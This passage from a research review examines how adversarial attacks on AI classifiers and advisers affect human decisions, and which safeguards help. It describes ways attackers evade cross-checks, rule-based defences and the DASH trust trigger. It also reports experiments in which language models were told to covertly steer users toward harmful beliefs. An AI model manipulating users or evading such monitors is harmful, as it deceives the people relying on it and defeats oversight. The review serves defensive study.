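| Animals | Attributes ("a panda is furry") and families of species | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Written words | The letters of each known word | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | Shape and content of each sign | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | Traces typical of harmful and harmless files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

Words probably gained the most because spelling is so redundant. If "house" is the only known word that fits "ho_se", the system can restore the missing letter. Road signs gained only 1.1 points, partly because the earlier method already did well.

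These guarantees cover the whole system, even when one altered picture misleads several models at once. They are therefore stronger evidence than Gürel and colleagues' tests, but they apply only to small changes. For the first three tasks, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of size 2.0 spread evenly shifts each value by just over one grey level. Shifting every value in a 20-by-20-pixel patch by 0.5 is a change of size about 17, which is far outside the guarantee.

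### Named concepts that can correct each other

A newer approach builds the redundancy into the model's vocabulary. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, start from a model that first recognises named attributes, such as colour and shape, and then works out the class:

P(*y*|*x*) = Σ*ₐ* P(*a*|*x*) · P(*y*|*a*)

The sum runs over every combination *a* of attributes. The first factor is the probability that image *x* has that combination, and the second is the probability of class *y* given the combination. In their example, a no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash. If an attack makes the colour look blue, most of the probability moves to "blue, round, slash". That combination is weak evidence for a no-entry sign, so the model may choose a different sign.

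Chen and Zhao's improved version counts a combination towards a class if it differs from one of the class's usual combinations in at most *r* attributes:

*r* = ⌊(*d* − 1)/2⌋

Here *d* is the smallest number of attributes by which any two classes differ, and the brackets mean rounding down. Error-correcting codes use the same formula to repair damaged messages. If *d* is 5, *r* is 2, so an image with two wrong attributes is still closer to its own class than to any other.

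The researchers tested this by having the model add up five handwritten digits shown in pictures. When they attacked one digit at a time, changing each pixel by up to 28 grey levels out of 255, the earlier version's accuracy fell below 40%, while the improved version's stayed above 80%. When they attacked two digits together, the improved version was still up to 37 percentage points ahead of the best alternative. Its advantage tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded *r*.

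The improved version did less well on road signs. It performed about the same as the earlier one, and both lost their lead over other concept-based models as the attacks grew stronger. Diamond-shaped signs in the data were always white, so the network had apparently learned to judge colour partly by shape. An attack on one attribute therefore also damaged recognition of the others. Adversarial training of the attribute recogniser reduced this effect and improved accuracy under attack.

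Chen and Zhao selected their images so that classes differed in at least three to five attributes, but real vessels can be more alike. A trawler and a trawler converted to carry missiles might differ in only one visible attribute, in which case *r* is zero and the method cannot correct any errors.

Their attacker also tried only to make attributes wrong, not to match another class. With five attributes and *r* set to 2, an attacker who changes three attributes to fit a different class brings the image within two attributes of that class. The system would then "correct" the remaining two to match the attacker's chosen class.

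### Camera, radar and radio at sea

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested checks that compare sensors with one another, using recordings from an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates. An operator on shore controls the boat and depends on its sensors to know what is nearby. The software combines a camera, radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size by radio. AIS messages are easy to fake because the protocol is unsecured.

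An object detector for each source reports contacts with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then checks whether the other sources show the same contact, whether the positions agree, and whether the size in the AIS message matches the radar return. Each of these three checks raises the confidence by a fixed amount if the contact passes and lowers it by the same amount if the contact fails, but the confidence always stays between 0 and 1.

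The next table gives the average error in confidence. The correct confidence for a false contact is 0, so the error equals the system's confidence in that contact.

| Situation | Detector alone | With the checks | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.38 | 0.25 | Not tested |
| Perturbation that creates false contacts | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (adversarial training) |
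| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.71 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Three false signals | 0.80 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Five false signals | 0.78 | 0.64 | Not tested |

The checks removed all the fakes that came from one source. Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example adjustment. If each failed check lowered a contact's score by that much, failing all three would lower it by 0.9, enough to bring almost any contact's score to zero.

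With three false signals, however, the average confidence in a fake was 0.69, well above the 0.3 that the detectors require to report a contact. Walter and colleagues explain that more signals improve the system's results by giving it more information. This fits the small improvement from three signals to five, but not the jump from 0.00 with one signal to 0.69 with three. More likely, the false AIS and radar signals confirmed each other, much as the faked radar return did in the invented case.

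Simple image compression protected against perturbations better than the checks did. Walter and colleagues reply that compression can also erase small, distant boats and that attackers can design perturbations to survive it. Both objections are reasonable, but their own attack wasn't designed to pass the checks either. It maximised the confidence of the radar and AIS detectors, not the final score.

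The three sources are also less independent than they seem. The software combines the camera picture, radar display and AIS chart into a single image, which all three detectors read. An intruder who can alter that image, as in van Lier and colleagues' attack on a camera feed, can affect all three detectors at once without sending any false signal.

Walter and colleagues assume that radar is hard to fake. The size check should catch an attacker who broadcasts a tanker's details from the position of a small buoy, since the buoy's radar return is too small. Cheap corner reflectors can brighten a return, as the RAND tests showed, but making a buoy look as long as a tanker takes more effort. The study tested only invented contacts. An attack that hides a real ship from the camera should conflict with the radar, but the researchers didn't measure how often the system would detect this.

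A stealthy or very small boat may show up on only one sensor even when nobody is attacking. In the test without attacks, the checks reduced the average error, but the errors varied more from contact to contact (a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.17). One would expect this if the system became surer of most real vessels and less sure of a few.

### When built-in knowledge protects the system

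A rule must have few exceptions, if any. Some factory trawlers are over 100 metres long, so the rule about fishing boats is wrong for them. Suppose 1% of undisguised vessels break the rule and one vessel in 10,000 is a disguised warship. Even if the rule flags every disguised warship, it also flags about a hundred undisguised vessels for each one. Weights reduce this problem because a single broken rule need not decide the answer, but a rule with a lower weight is also easier for an attacker to outweigh.

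The rule must also exclude the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Corallo and colleagues studied this with DeepProbLog, a system in which a neural network identifies concepts in an image and a fixed logical program computes the answer from them. They planted triggers by adding altered images with false labels to the training data, then compared DeepProbLog with ordinary networks that used the same image-processing component, across four tasks and eight versions of the attack.

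Suppose the program knows that one digit is 9 and must read a second digit from a picture to find their sum. No digit added to 9 gives 3, so a trigger can't produce that answer without breaking the rules of arithmetic. But it can produce 12 if it makes the network misread the picture as a 3. Corallo and colleagues call an answer like 12 reachable. They found that rules could greatly improve resistance when the attacker wanted an unreachable answer, but gave little protection when any wrong answer would do.

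An attacker who knows the rules can therefore choose a wrong answer that obeys them. The attackers in this study didn't know the system's design and couldn't change its rules, so the results don't represent the worst case. In a harbour, the finding implies that rules about length and speed will expose a warship disguised as a fishing boat but not one disguised as a coastguard cutter of the same size.

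Finally, the evidence for the rule has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. A separate radar meets this condition better than a shape detector that reads the altered picture. Checks against physical limits are also weak when they use data the attacker wrote. A speed calculated from forged AIS positions reveals a careless forgery, but the attacker can choose positions that give a plausible speed.

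### What a checked answer does to trust

Designers often expect familiar concepts and rules to increase trust. In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) describe networks that express their decisions as logical formulas, and argue that this clarity may help create trust and reveal bias. One of their formulas, "snow and tree ⇔ wolf", shows that the model recognises wolves by the landscape, which a heat map might show less clearly.

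Built-in knowledge could make a manipulated answer easier to catch in the same way. An officer who sees "fishing boat; length 30 metres; speed 25 knots" may question the speed even if the system has accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. This gives the idea some support, although their participants were reading text from a language model without built-in rules.

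An attack can also satisfy the built-in rules and produce an answer with consistent concepts and no warning. The absence of a warning can itself be persuasive. Walter and colleagues' display turns the boxes around matching contacts green. If an attacker fakes both the AIS message and the radar return, the operator may see a green box around a ship that doesn't exist. The finding that expert-sounding explanations kept trust high suggests that people might also trust such a box.

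Named concepts can mislead even when the final answer is right. Corallo and colleagues discuss "reasoning shortcuts", in which a model satisfies its rules but has learned the wrong meaning for a concept. For example, a driving assistant that must brake for a red light or a pedestrian could confuse the two and still always brake correctly, while giving the wrong reason. A user who checked only its decisions would have no cause to doubt its concepts until someone exploited the confusion.

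The formulas for joint decisions show how effective a check has to be to outweigh this false reassurance. Let *c* be the share of attacks that the check catches, and suppose that people ignore the advice when it raises a warning and decide with their unaided accuracy *h*. When an attack passes the check, they abandon a right answer with probability *w*′, compared with *w* if the system had no check. Their accuracy on attacked cases is then

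*h*(1 − (1 − *c*)*w*′),

compared with *h*(1 − *w*) without the check. The check helps on these cases only if

*c* > 1 − *w*/*w*′.

In the dermatology study, *w* was 0.35 overall and 0.65 when physicians thought a passage supported the model's wrong answer. If a "verified" mark had as strong an effect as those passages, the check would have to catch more than 46% of attacks to improve accuracy on attacked cases. With *h* at 0.71, a check that caught 90% would raise that accuracy from 0.46 to 0.66, while a check that attackers had learned to evade completely would lower it to 0.25. The 0.65 figure is imprecise, and a mark may persuade people less than a textbook passage does, so the real threshold could be much lower.

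None of these studies tests built-in knowledge, an attack and a human decision together. Walter and colleagues designed their score for operators but didn't test it with them, and the other tests of rule-based defences measured what the software did. The experiments on human decisions used AI advice without such defences. They make both effects plausible but can't show which is larger.

### How the user's expertise matters

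Named concepts help only people who can judge them. An experienced watch officer knows how long the local fishing boats are and would question a length of 60 metres. A new recruit might see three plausible measurements and feel reassured. Similarly, in the brain scan and mammogram studies described earlier, wrong advice misled inexperienced readers far more than very experienced ones. The expertise that helps is probably in the subject rather than in computing, because participants with advanced technical experience noticed compromised assistants no more often than others did.

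Rules built into the software could help novices most, by supplying a check that they can't make themselves. Experts gain less from a rule they would have applied anyway. But novices are also less likely to notice when an attack has passed the check, so such an attack may harm them most.

An expert's review is also less independent if the expert and the software use the same knowledge. Suppose the officer and the system both refuse to classify a vessel as a fishing boat if it is too long or too fast. An attacker who fakes the length and speed defeats both checks, so the officer's agreement adds no evidence. The officer provides an independent check only when they use knowledge the developers left out, such as that the fishing season has closed or that no boat left the harbour that morning.

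Experts are also more likely to notice when a rule is wrong. An officer who knows a particular 70-metre trawler and sees the system reject it every week may start to ignore the system's warnings about length. An attacker could exploit this without altering the software by disguising a ship as that trawler.

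## Procedures that protect the joint decision

A watch officer who identifies a vessel before looking at the software's label gives a more independent opinion than one who looks at the label first. Procedures like this change how people use the model's advice without changing the model. Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings, briefings and forced replies on people whose AI assistant was deliberately steering them. Most evidence on other procedures comes from ordinary errors, when nobody was trying to defeat the procedure.

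### Warnings during a manipulated conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a language model for advice. The researchers had told the model to push each person towards a harmful belief, such as one that favoured riskier financial decisions, and to hide this aim. After the model's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Under each manipulative reply, they then saw a tag with the kind of pressure it used, and they could click to see the phrase and the hidden aim.

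Participants rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the model's target without warnings and 3.3 points with them.

These warnings were unusually accurate because the interface took them from the model's own plan, which a real attacker would not supply. When Smith and colleagues had another language model label the tactics from the text alone, its labels matched human readers' labels barely more often than chance. The 12-point difference therefore shows the effect of nearly perfect warnings.

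*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that made mistakes. In the experiment, 150 people used an assistant to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The assistant tried to influence them in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them or favouring one hotel. After each of those 10 replies, participants chose whether to follow its recommendation.

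| Safeguard | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no safeguard. With 30 people per group, the experiment can't reliably rank the four safeguards. Following a recommendation wasn't always a mistake, since a suggestion that comes with a compliment may still be good. The hotel choice is a better test because the assistant favoured the hotel that was more expensive and had a lower rating. Half the participants with no safeguard chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

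Judged against the researchers' script, the detector caught 87% of the manipulative replies but also flagged about 23% of the others, and about one warning in three was a false alarm. If only one reply in a thousand were manipulative, the same detector would raise about 260 false alarms for each manipulation it caught, and people would soon stop reading the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated warnings lose their effect, and that changing their appearance slows this loss.

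An attacker who knows about the detector can reword the advice until no warning appears, or provoke warnings about sound advice to get people to abandon the system. Neither experiment tested these tactics.

It is also unclear whether warnings make people more discerning or only more suspicious. Smith and colleagues had no group with an honest assistant, so they couldn't measure how much good advice the warnings would have led people to reject. Warned participants asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages, which suggests they mostly discounted the advice without checking it.

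The percentages reported from another study, by Tordjman, probably don't show how much a general warning improves detection. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* reports that radiologists in the study identified 41% of synthetic X-rays unprompted and 75% after learning that some were present. But ReachMD says that 7 of 17 radiologists, also 41%, had recognised that some images were synthetic, so the two percentages probably measure different things.

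### Prompts that force reflection

A forced-reflection prompt makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by writing down why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It describes an earlier experiment in which such prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people found the most effective prompts the most frustrating.

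That experiment involved ordinary errors. In *AI Watchdog*, which tested deliberate steering, requiring a written reply had no detectable advantage over a warning that people could dismiss. The software accepted any reply, however short, so some participants may have typed a few words just to continue. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forced reflection did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

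If a prompt asks people to justify accepting the AI's advice, an attacker can supply an explanation for them to repeat. In *When AI Persuades*, people trusted wrong answers with crafted explanations almost as much as right ones on medium and hard questions. A prompt that asks what evidence would contradict the advice is probably harder to defeat, because the person has to look beyond what the attacker wrote.

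### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

If a radiologist records an opinion before the software shows its own, the advice can't influence that first opinion, and any disagreement becomes visible. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise earlier research in which such procedures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Those experiments covered only single decisions and ordinary errors.

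People can still abandon a judgment after recording it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. People seem less likely to switch when they are more confident in their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with multiplying the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who would switch half the time at one level would switch about 37% of the time at the next. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of 27 people, and the researchers did not vary confidence experimentally.

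The form should also let people record that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which showing AI advice reduced "don't know" answers by about 33 percentage points. Higher stakes did not reverse the drop. If an analyst records "don't know" and then adopts the AI's assessment, a supervisor can see that the assessment depends entirely on the AI.

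Examining each case without help takes time. A radiologist can do this, but an analyst who needs a summary of 10,000 reports can't read them all first. Before reading the summary, the analyst can still write down what they expect and what kind of report would change their mind.

An informed attacker would choose hard cases, where first judgments are uncertain. An attacker who alters the evidence itself, for example by erasing a tumour from the scan, may mislead both the software and the radiologist's first judgment. Their agreement on the wrong answer would then look like confirmation.

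### Showing how sure the system is

People can rely on advice more selectively if the system shows how likely it is to be right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. A confidence display takes almost no time to read, but developers have to check that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

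This check covers only ordinary cases. To make the model give a chosen wrong answer, an attacker computes a perturbation that raises the probability the model gives to that answer. The display may then show 97% confidence even though the model has missed a tumour. The experiment did not include an attack, so its results can't show how people would respond to false confidence.

A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts in the comparison group accepted advice less as the study went on. The number of disagreements with the AI did not predict this decline. Giving advice selectively may therefore help experts stay receptive to it, but an attacker could exploit this by lowering the system's confidence about a convoy it would have identified correctly.

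### A second adviser

A second AI model helps if the attacker has not corrupted both. Suppose two models each classify 95% of scans correctly, with independent errors and only two possible answers. Even without an attack, they will disagree on 95 of every 1,000 scans, and the radiologist has to settle each one. An attack that fools only one model adds another disagreement to settle. If it fools both, the radiologist sees them agree on the wrong answer.

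Agreement between several AIs can also pressure people to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies this by recording people's predictions before they see any advice and their final predictions after they have read all the AIs' advice.

A second adviser should use different evidence from the first, just as cross-checks inside a model compare different sensors. Perturbations often transfer between models, so a second classifier reading the same altered scan may also fail. A second language model that searches the same collection will find the same planted documents. A human colleague who has not seen the AI's answer could also serve as the second adviser, but this is expensive.

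A second adviser may also fail to discount the first one's errors. In the trivia game, the language models that judged whom to believe did worse once the assistant became adversarial.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Source tracing lets people test an answer without relying on how convincing it sounds. In the foreign brigade case, the analyst would open the reports behind "several reports indicate that the brigade left" and find an unsigned post and a message from a supposed resident. Checking only the claims that would change the decision keeps the work to a few minutes.

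People often skip this step. Kim and colleagues' participants, who faced only ordinary errors, opened links about a quarter of the time.

A stricter procedure requires people to assess each document. In one version of the fact-checking task in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), participants rated how useful each document was. When an attacker may have planted reports, the analyst should instead ask who wrote each report, how the author could know what it says, and whether another report has the same origin. Usefulness is the wrong test in that case because an attacker writes a planted report to seem useful.

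For images, Wang and colleagues recommend digital signatures, transfer logs and hash verification. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes even slightly. A hospital that signs each scan's hash as the scan leaves the machine can later detect whether someone has altered it. But a signature doesn't prove that the content was true when it was signed. A camera will correctly sign a picture of a tank covered in adversarial patches, and an attacker can sign a false report.

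Tracing also fails if nobody has kept the original. The philosopher David Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that military sensors increasingly process data themselves and may pass on only what looks unusual, without the original image. Even when the image exists, a commander may not have time to look at it. Organisations therefore have to decide in advance which evidence to keep and who will check it in an emergency.

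### Training with planted errors

Trainers can insert wrong advice into an exercise, let people act on it, and then show them what they missed. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need this kind of experience and that being told about AI's weaknesses is not enough. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in 1961. The theory holds that exposure to a weak form of a misleading argument helps people resist stronger ones later.

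Research on misinformation partly supports this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people judge content without making them distrust everything. But they also cite five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, in which inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation and helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

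Studies of AI advice are less encouraging. The briefings in *AI Watchdog* had no statistically clear effect, and physicians in the Pakistani trial still accepted planted errors after 20 hours of training in using language models. Training in the subject itself may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced breast-imaging residents were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the study included only 20 residents.

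Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI* that military commanders must know enough about AI systems to challenge them. They call for more experimentation in exercises but do not report a trial.

A training exercise in which half the advice is wrong could teach people to reject nearly all of it. A better one would include many cases in which the advice is correct, and would score people both on accepting wrong advice and on rejecting correct advice. Trainers should also vary the planted errors, because an informed attacker would avoid the ones people have practised on. Planting errors in live work would test people more realistically, but in medicine a patient could be harmed if nobody corrected the error in time.

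### Bait tasks in the DASH simulation

An organisation can also use bait tasks, to which it already knows the answers, to check whether an attacker has taken over part of the team. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) simulated a surveillance team of unmanned ground vehicles, an AI classifier, a human analyst and a command centre. The command centre sometimes asked vehicles to photograph objects it had placed, gave the classifier false detections, or showed the analyst images that others had already verified. If a member failed a bait task, the centre reinstalled the vehicle's software, retrained the classifier or replaced the analyst.

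The simulation involved no real operators. Wan and colleagues assumed that an attack succeeds 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the classifier and 5% against the analyst. They fixed these rates in the main tests and varied the analyst's rate from 2% to 20% in one further test. They justify the 5% rate by the security training that analysts receive. That 5% covers attempts to deceive or recruit the analyst, so it is not an estimate of how often an honest analyst accepts corrupted advice.

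When attacks had their highest assumed success rates, the team completed more than 80% of its missions. Without bait tasks it completed about 60%, and with no defences or coordination about 10%. In a separate test, the researchers raised attack frequency to its maximum. They report the protected team's success under heavy attack as about 80%, 70% and 60% in different parts of the paper, so the exact benefit is uncertain. They also report that the full system cost 20% to 30% more to run than the alternatives.

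The attackers did not adapt to the bait tasks, and the trust formula suggests how they could. Each member's trust score is

*T* = (*N*_c + 10) / (*N* + 10) · e^(−0.001*t*),

where *N* is the number of tasks completed, *N*_c is the number on which the classifier and the analyst agreed, and *t* rises by one with each task. A score below 0.3 triggers a bait task. If the two disagree on every task, this happens after 23 tasks. If they disagree on one task in ten, it takes about 1,100 tasks, barely sooner than the 1,200 or so it takes when they always agree. An attacker who corrupts only the decisive task would almost certainly escape this trigger. Bait tasks at random times would be a better defence, provided the attacker can't distinguish them from real ones.

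The classifier also refers a case to the analyst only when its confidence is low, so an attack that caused a wrong classification with high confidence would keep the analyst out of the decision.

### Working without the AI

DASH keeps spare vehicles, classifiers and analysts ready to take over during repairs. Many organisations will have no clean replacement system, so their staff need a plan for working without one. The plan should state who can switch the AI off, what evidence would justify doing so, and which work has priority.

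Switching off the AI unnecessarily reduces the hypothetical radiologist's correct decisions by about 12 per 100 scans. By the break-even formula, switching it off improves average accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy has fallen below about 63%. An attacker might therefore provoke a shutdown by causing a few obvious errors or falsely claiming responsibility for an attack. Suspending the AI only for the affected scanner or type of case would limit the loss of accuracy.

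Rehearsing work without the AI maintains people's unaided accuracy, which they also need to recognise wrong advice while the AI is running. A hospital can rehearse with old scans that have known diagnoses, so that no current patient receives a less accurate reading. Intelligence analysts can't rehearse reading everything by hand, but they can practise answering a few urgent questions from original reports.

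### When extra doubt is worth its cost

The main objections to these safeguards are that they take time and that they may make people reject right advice as well as wrong advice. Safeguards that only make people more suspicious are open to the second objection, but some others seem to avoid it. Displaying confidence and adding links both improved people's responses to right and wrong advice, at least with ordinary errors.

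Suppose a reflection prompt lowers the chance that the radiologist abandons a correct reading for wrong advice, from 30% to 15%, but also lowers the chance that they accept correct advice after a misreading, from 70% to 60%. The radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly when working alone, and the AI is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 scans when there is no attack.

- On the 50 scans with wrong advice, the prompt saves 50 × 0.80 × 0.15 = 6 correct decisions.
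- On the 950 with right advice, it loses 950 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 19.

The prompt therefore causes 13 more errors than it prevents. If an attacker corrupts ten of the 950 sound recommendations, the prompt prevents another 1.2 errors and causes 18.8 instead of 19. It is then worth using only if an error on an attacked scan does at least 11 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the prompt takes a minute per scan, it also takes nearly 17 hours of the radiologist's time.

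The result changes if the hospital can identify 100 scans that include all ten attacked ones. Using the prompt on only those 100 scans would save about 1.7 decisions and lose about the same number, so the gains and losses balance if all errors do equal harm. The prompt would take less than two hours in total, and it would be worthwhile if errors on attacked scans do enough extra harm to outweigh the value of that time.

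An attacker who learns which scans get the prompt will target the others. The hospital can make this harder by also using the prompt on a random sample of the remaining scans, but it will lose some correct advice on that sample.

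## How to measure decision quality under attack

The conclusion about the reflection prompt depended on invented rates. To measure real rates, researchers have to compare several groups of people on the same cases. Most experiments on attacks, including the bird experiment, the trivia game and Smith and colleagues' study of warnings, lack at least one of these groups.

### Five groups and what they show

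A sound experiment randomly assigns people to five groups. One group decides without AI. The other four use the AI system: one with the system clean, one with it under attack, one with ordinary errors as frequent as those the attack causes, and one with it under attack but with a safeguard.

The hypothetical radiologist illustrates what to expect. The easy and hard scans and the switching rates are the same as before, including the 50% chance that the radiologist abandons a correct reading of a hard scan when the AI contradicts it.

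The clean system is wrong on 5% of scans. The error rate rises to 40% both under attack and in the comparison with ordinary errors, but the attacker puts every error on a hard scan, while the ordinary errors fall at random. The safeguard halves the chance that the radiologist abandons a correct reading and has no other effect.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
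| Clean system against no system | The value of the system when nobody interferes | 92% against 80% |
| Attacked against clean | The total harm of the attack | 71% against 92% |
| Ordinary errors against clean | The harm from having more errors | 76% against 92% |
| Attacked against ordinary errors | The harm from the attacker's choice of cases and answers | 71% against 76% |
| Attacked with safeguard against attacked | What the safeguard recovers | 78% against 71% |
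| Attacked with safeguard against no system | Whether people should keep using the system | 78% against 80% |

Of the 21 points lost to the attack, 16 come from the number of errors and 5 from the attacker's choice of which cases have them. Without the ordinary-error group, researchers would attribute all 21 points to the attacker's skill. They should use the model's real mistakes in that group, because models often err more on hard cases, as Chanda and colleagues' model did. Using real mistakes would make the 5-point gap smaller.

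A sixth group, which uses the clean system with the safeguard, is worth the expense because it shows how much correct advice the safeguard makes people reject. Without this group, a safeguard that makes people distrust all advice can look like a success.

Participants shouldn't know about the attack beforehand, since people who expect fakes look for them. Researchers can ask afterwards whether anything seemed wrong, and then explain the attack. Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice lets researchers measure directly how often they switch, but it also helps protect them against the attack, so researchers still need a group that works alone.

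Trust ratings, including the trust miscalibration gap, can't replace measuring people's decisions. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the human-factors researcher Myke Cohen points out that transparent design can raise users' trust without improving their decisions.

### Why accuracy can hide the harm

An analyst screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real threats. With the clean system, the analyst detects 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless cases. An attack cuts detection to 70% and doesn't change the false alarm rate. A missed threat counts as a loss of 100, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

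| | Clean system | Attacked system |
|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 45 | 35 |
| Threats missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless cases cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Total cost | 595 | 1,595 |

Missed threats triple, but accuracy falls by only one point because 95% of the cases are harmless. An analyst who never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate and miss all 50 threats.

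The weighted total depends on the weights, which reflect a judgment about consequences. In Cohen's example, an airport security officer who hears that an AI is 90% confident about a bag may still search it by hand, because missing a weapon could be catastrophic. If a miss has a weight of only 10, the attack raises the total from 145 to 245. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the results, preferably with people who do the job.

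The overall detection rate can understate how well an attack worked. Suppose an analyst caught 35 of 50 threats, or 70%, and the attacker had corrupted 20 of the 50. If the analyst caught 27 of the 30 uncorrupted threats, or 90%, then they caught only 8 of the 20 corrupted ones, or 40%. An experiment should report the detection rate for attacked cases separately.

### Sensitivity and bias

An analyst can miss more threats because threats have become harder to recognise, or because the analyst has become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each case gives the analyst some evidence of a threat, and that the analyst raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for harmless cases and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for threats.

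Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of threats detected, *F* is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged as threats, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A positive *c* means the analyst leans towards answering "no threat".

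- **Clean system:** *z*(0.90) is 1.282 and *z*(0.10) is −1.282, so *d*′ is about 2.56 and *c* is 0.
- **Attacked system:** *z*(0.70) is 0.524, so *d*′ is about 1.81 and *c* is 0.38.

The analyst may be no more reluctant than before, even though *c* has risen. The false-alarm rate is still 10%, so the threshold has not moved relative to the harmless cases. The attack has moved the threats closer to the harmless cases, which also moves the midpoint from which *c* is measured. Researchers should therefore publish *H* and *F* along with the two summary measures.

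A different attack could lower detection to 70% without affecting sensitivity, for instance by flooding the analyst with false alarms until they stop reporting doubtful cases. If *d*′ stays at 2.56, the false-alarm rate falls to about 2%, or 20 cases. Judged by accuracy alone, the analyst seems to improve, from 90% to 96.5%, even though missed threats triple and the cost rises from 595 to about 1,520.

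The two attacks need different remedies. A reluctant analyst needs encouragement to report doubtful cases, while an analyst who can no longer recognise threats needs better evidence, such as a second sensor. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm also limits the damage for that second analyst. At these costs, an analyst with a *d*′ of 1.81 does best by raising an alarm on about half of the harmless cases. They would miss about two threats, and the total cost would be about 650 instead of 1,595. With the clean system, the best threshold gives a cost of about 380. Lowering the threshold only works if the analyst knows about the attack and someone has time to check about 480 false alarms.

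The formulas fit less well when an attack affects only some threats, because the corrupted threats then have their own curve. For the 20 corrupted threats, 40% of which are detected, *d*′ is about 1.03. The overall *d*′ of 1.81 describes neither these threats nor the 30 that the attacker left alone.

### How many decisions an experiment needs

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent decisions in each group:

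*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

Decisions by the same person are correlated, since a careful reader tends to be careful throughout. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, researchers must multiply the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 840 decisions, or about 42 people, and five groups need about 210 people. By comparison, the Pakistani trial of flawed recommendations had 44 physicians in total, and the study by Zhou and colleagues had five radiologists.

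Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people needed by less than one might expect. A group still needs about 32 people if each makes 100 decisions, and at least 29 however many decisions each makes. Smaller effects require much larger samples. To show that a safeguard recovers half the loss, by raising accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers need about 1,250 independent decisions per group, which takes about 180 people making 20 decisions each.

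The choice of measure can matter more than the number of participants. In the screening example, detecting the fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% would take about 14,700 independent cases per group. Detecting the fall in the share of threats caught, from 90% to 70%, would take 59 threats, or about 1,180 cases if 5% are threats. Researchers could shorten the experiment by including more threats, but people may change their threshold for flagging a case when threats are common, as radiologists may when reading a batch of scans likely to show cancer.

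If each person used both the clean and the attacked system, the study would need fewer people, because each would serve as their own comparison. But distrust of the attacked system would carry over to the clean one.

### Whether the results apply to real work

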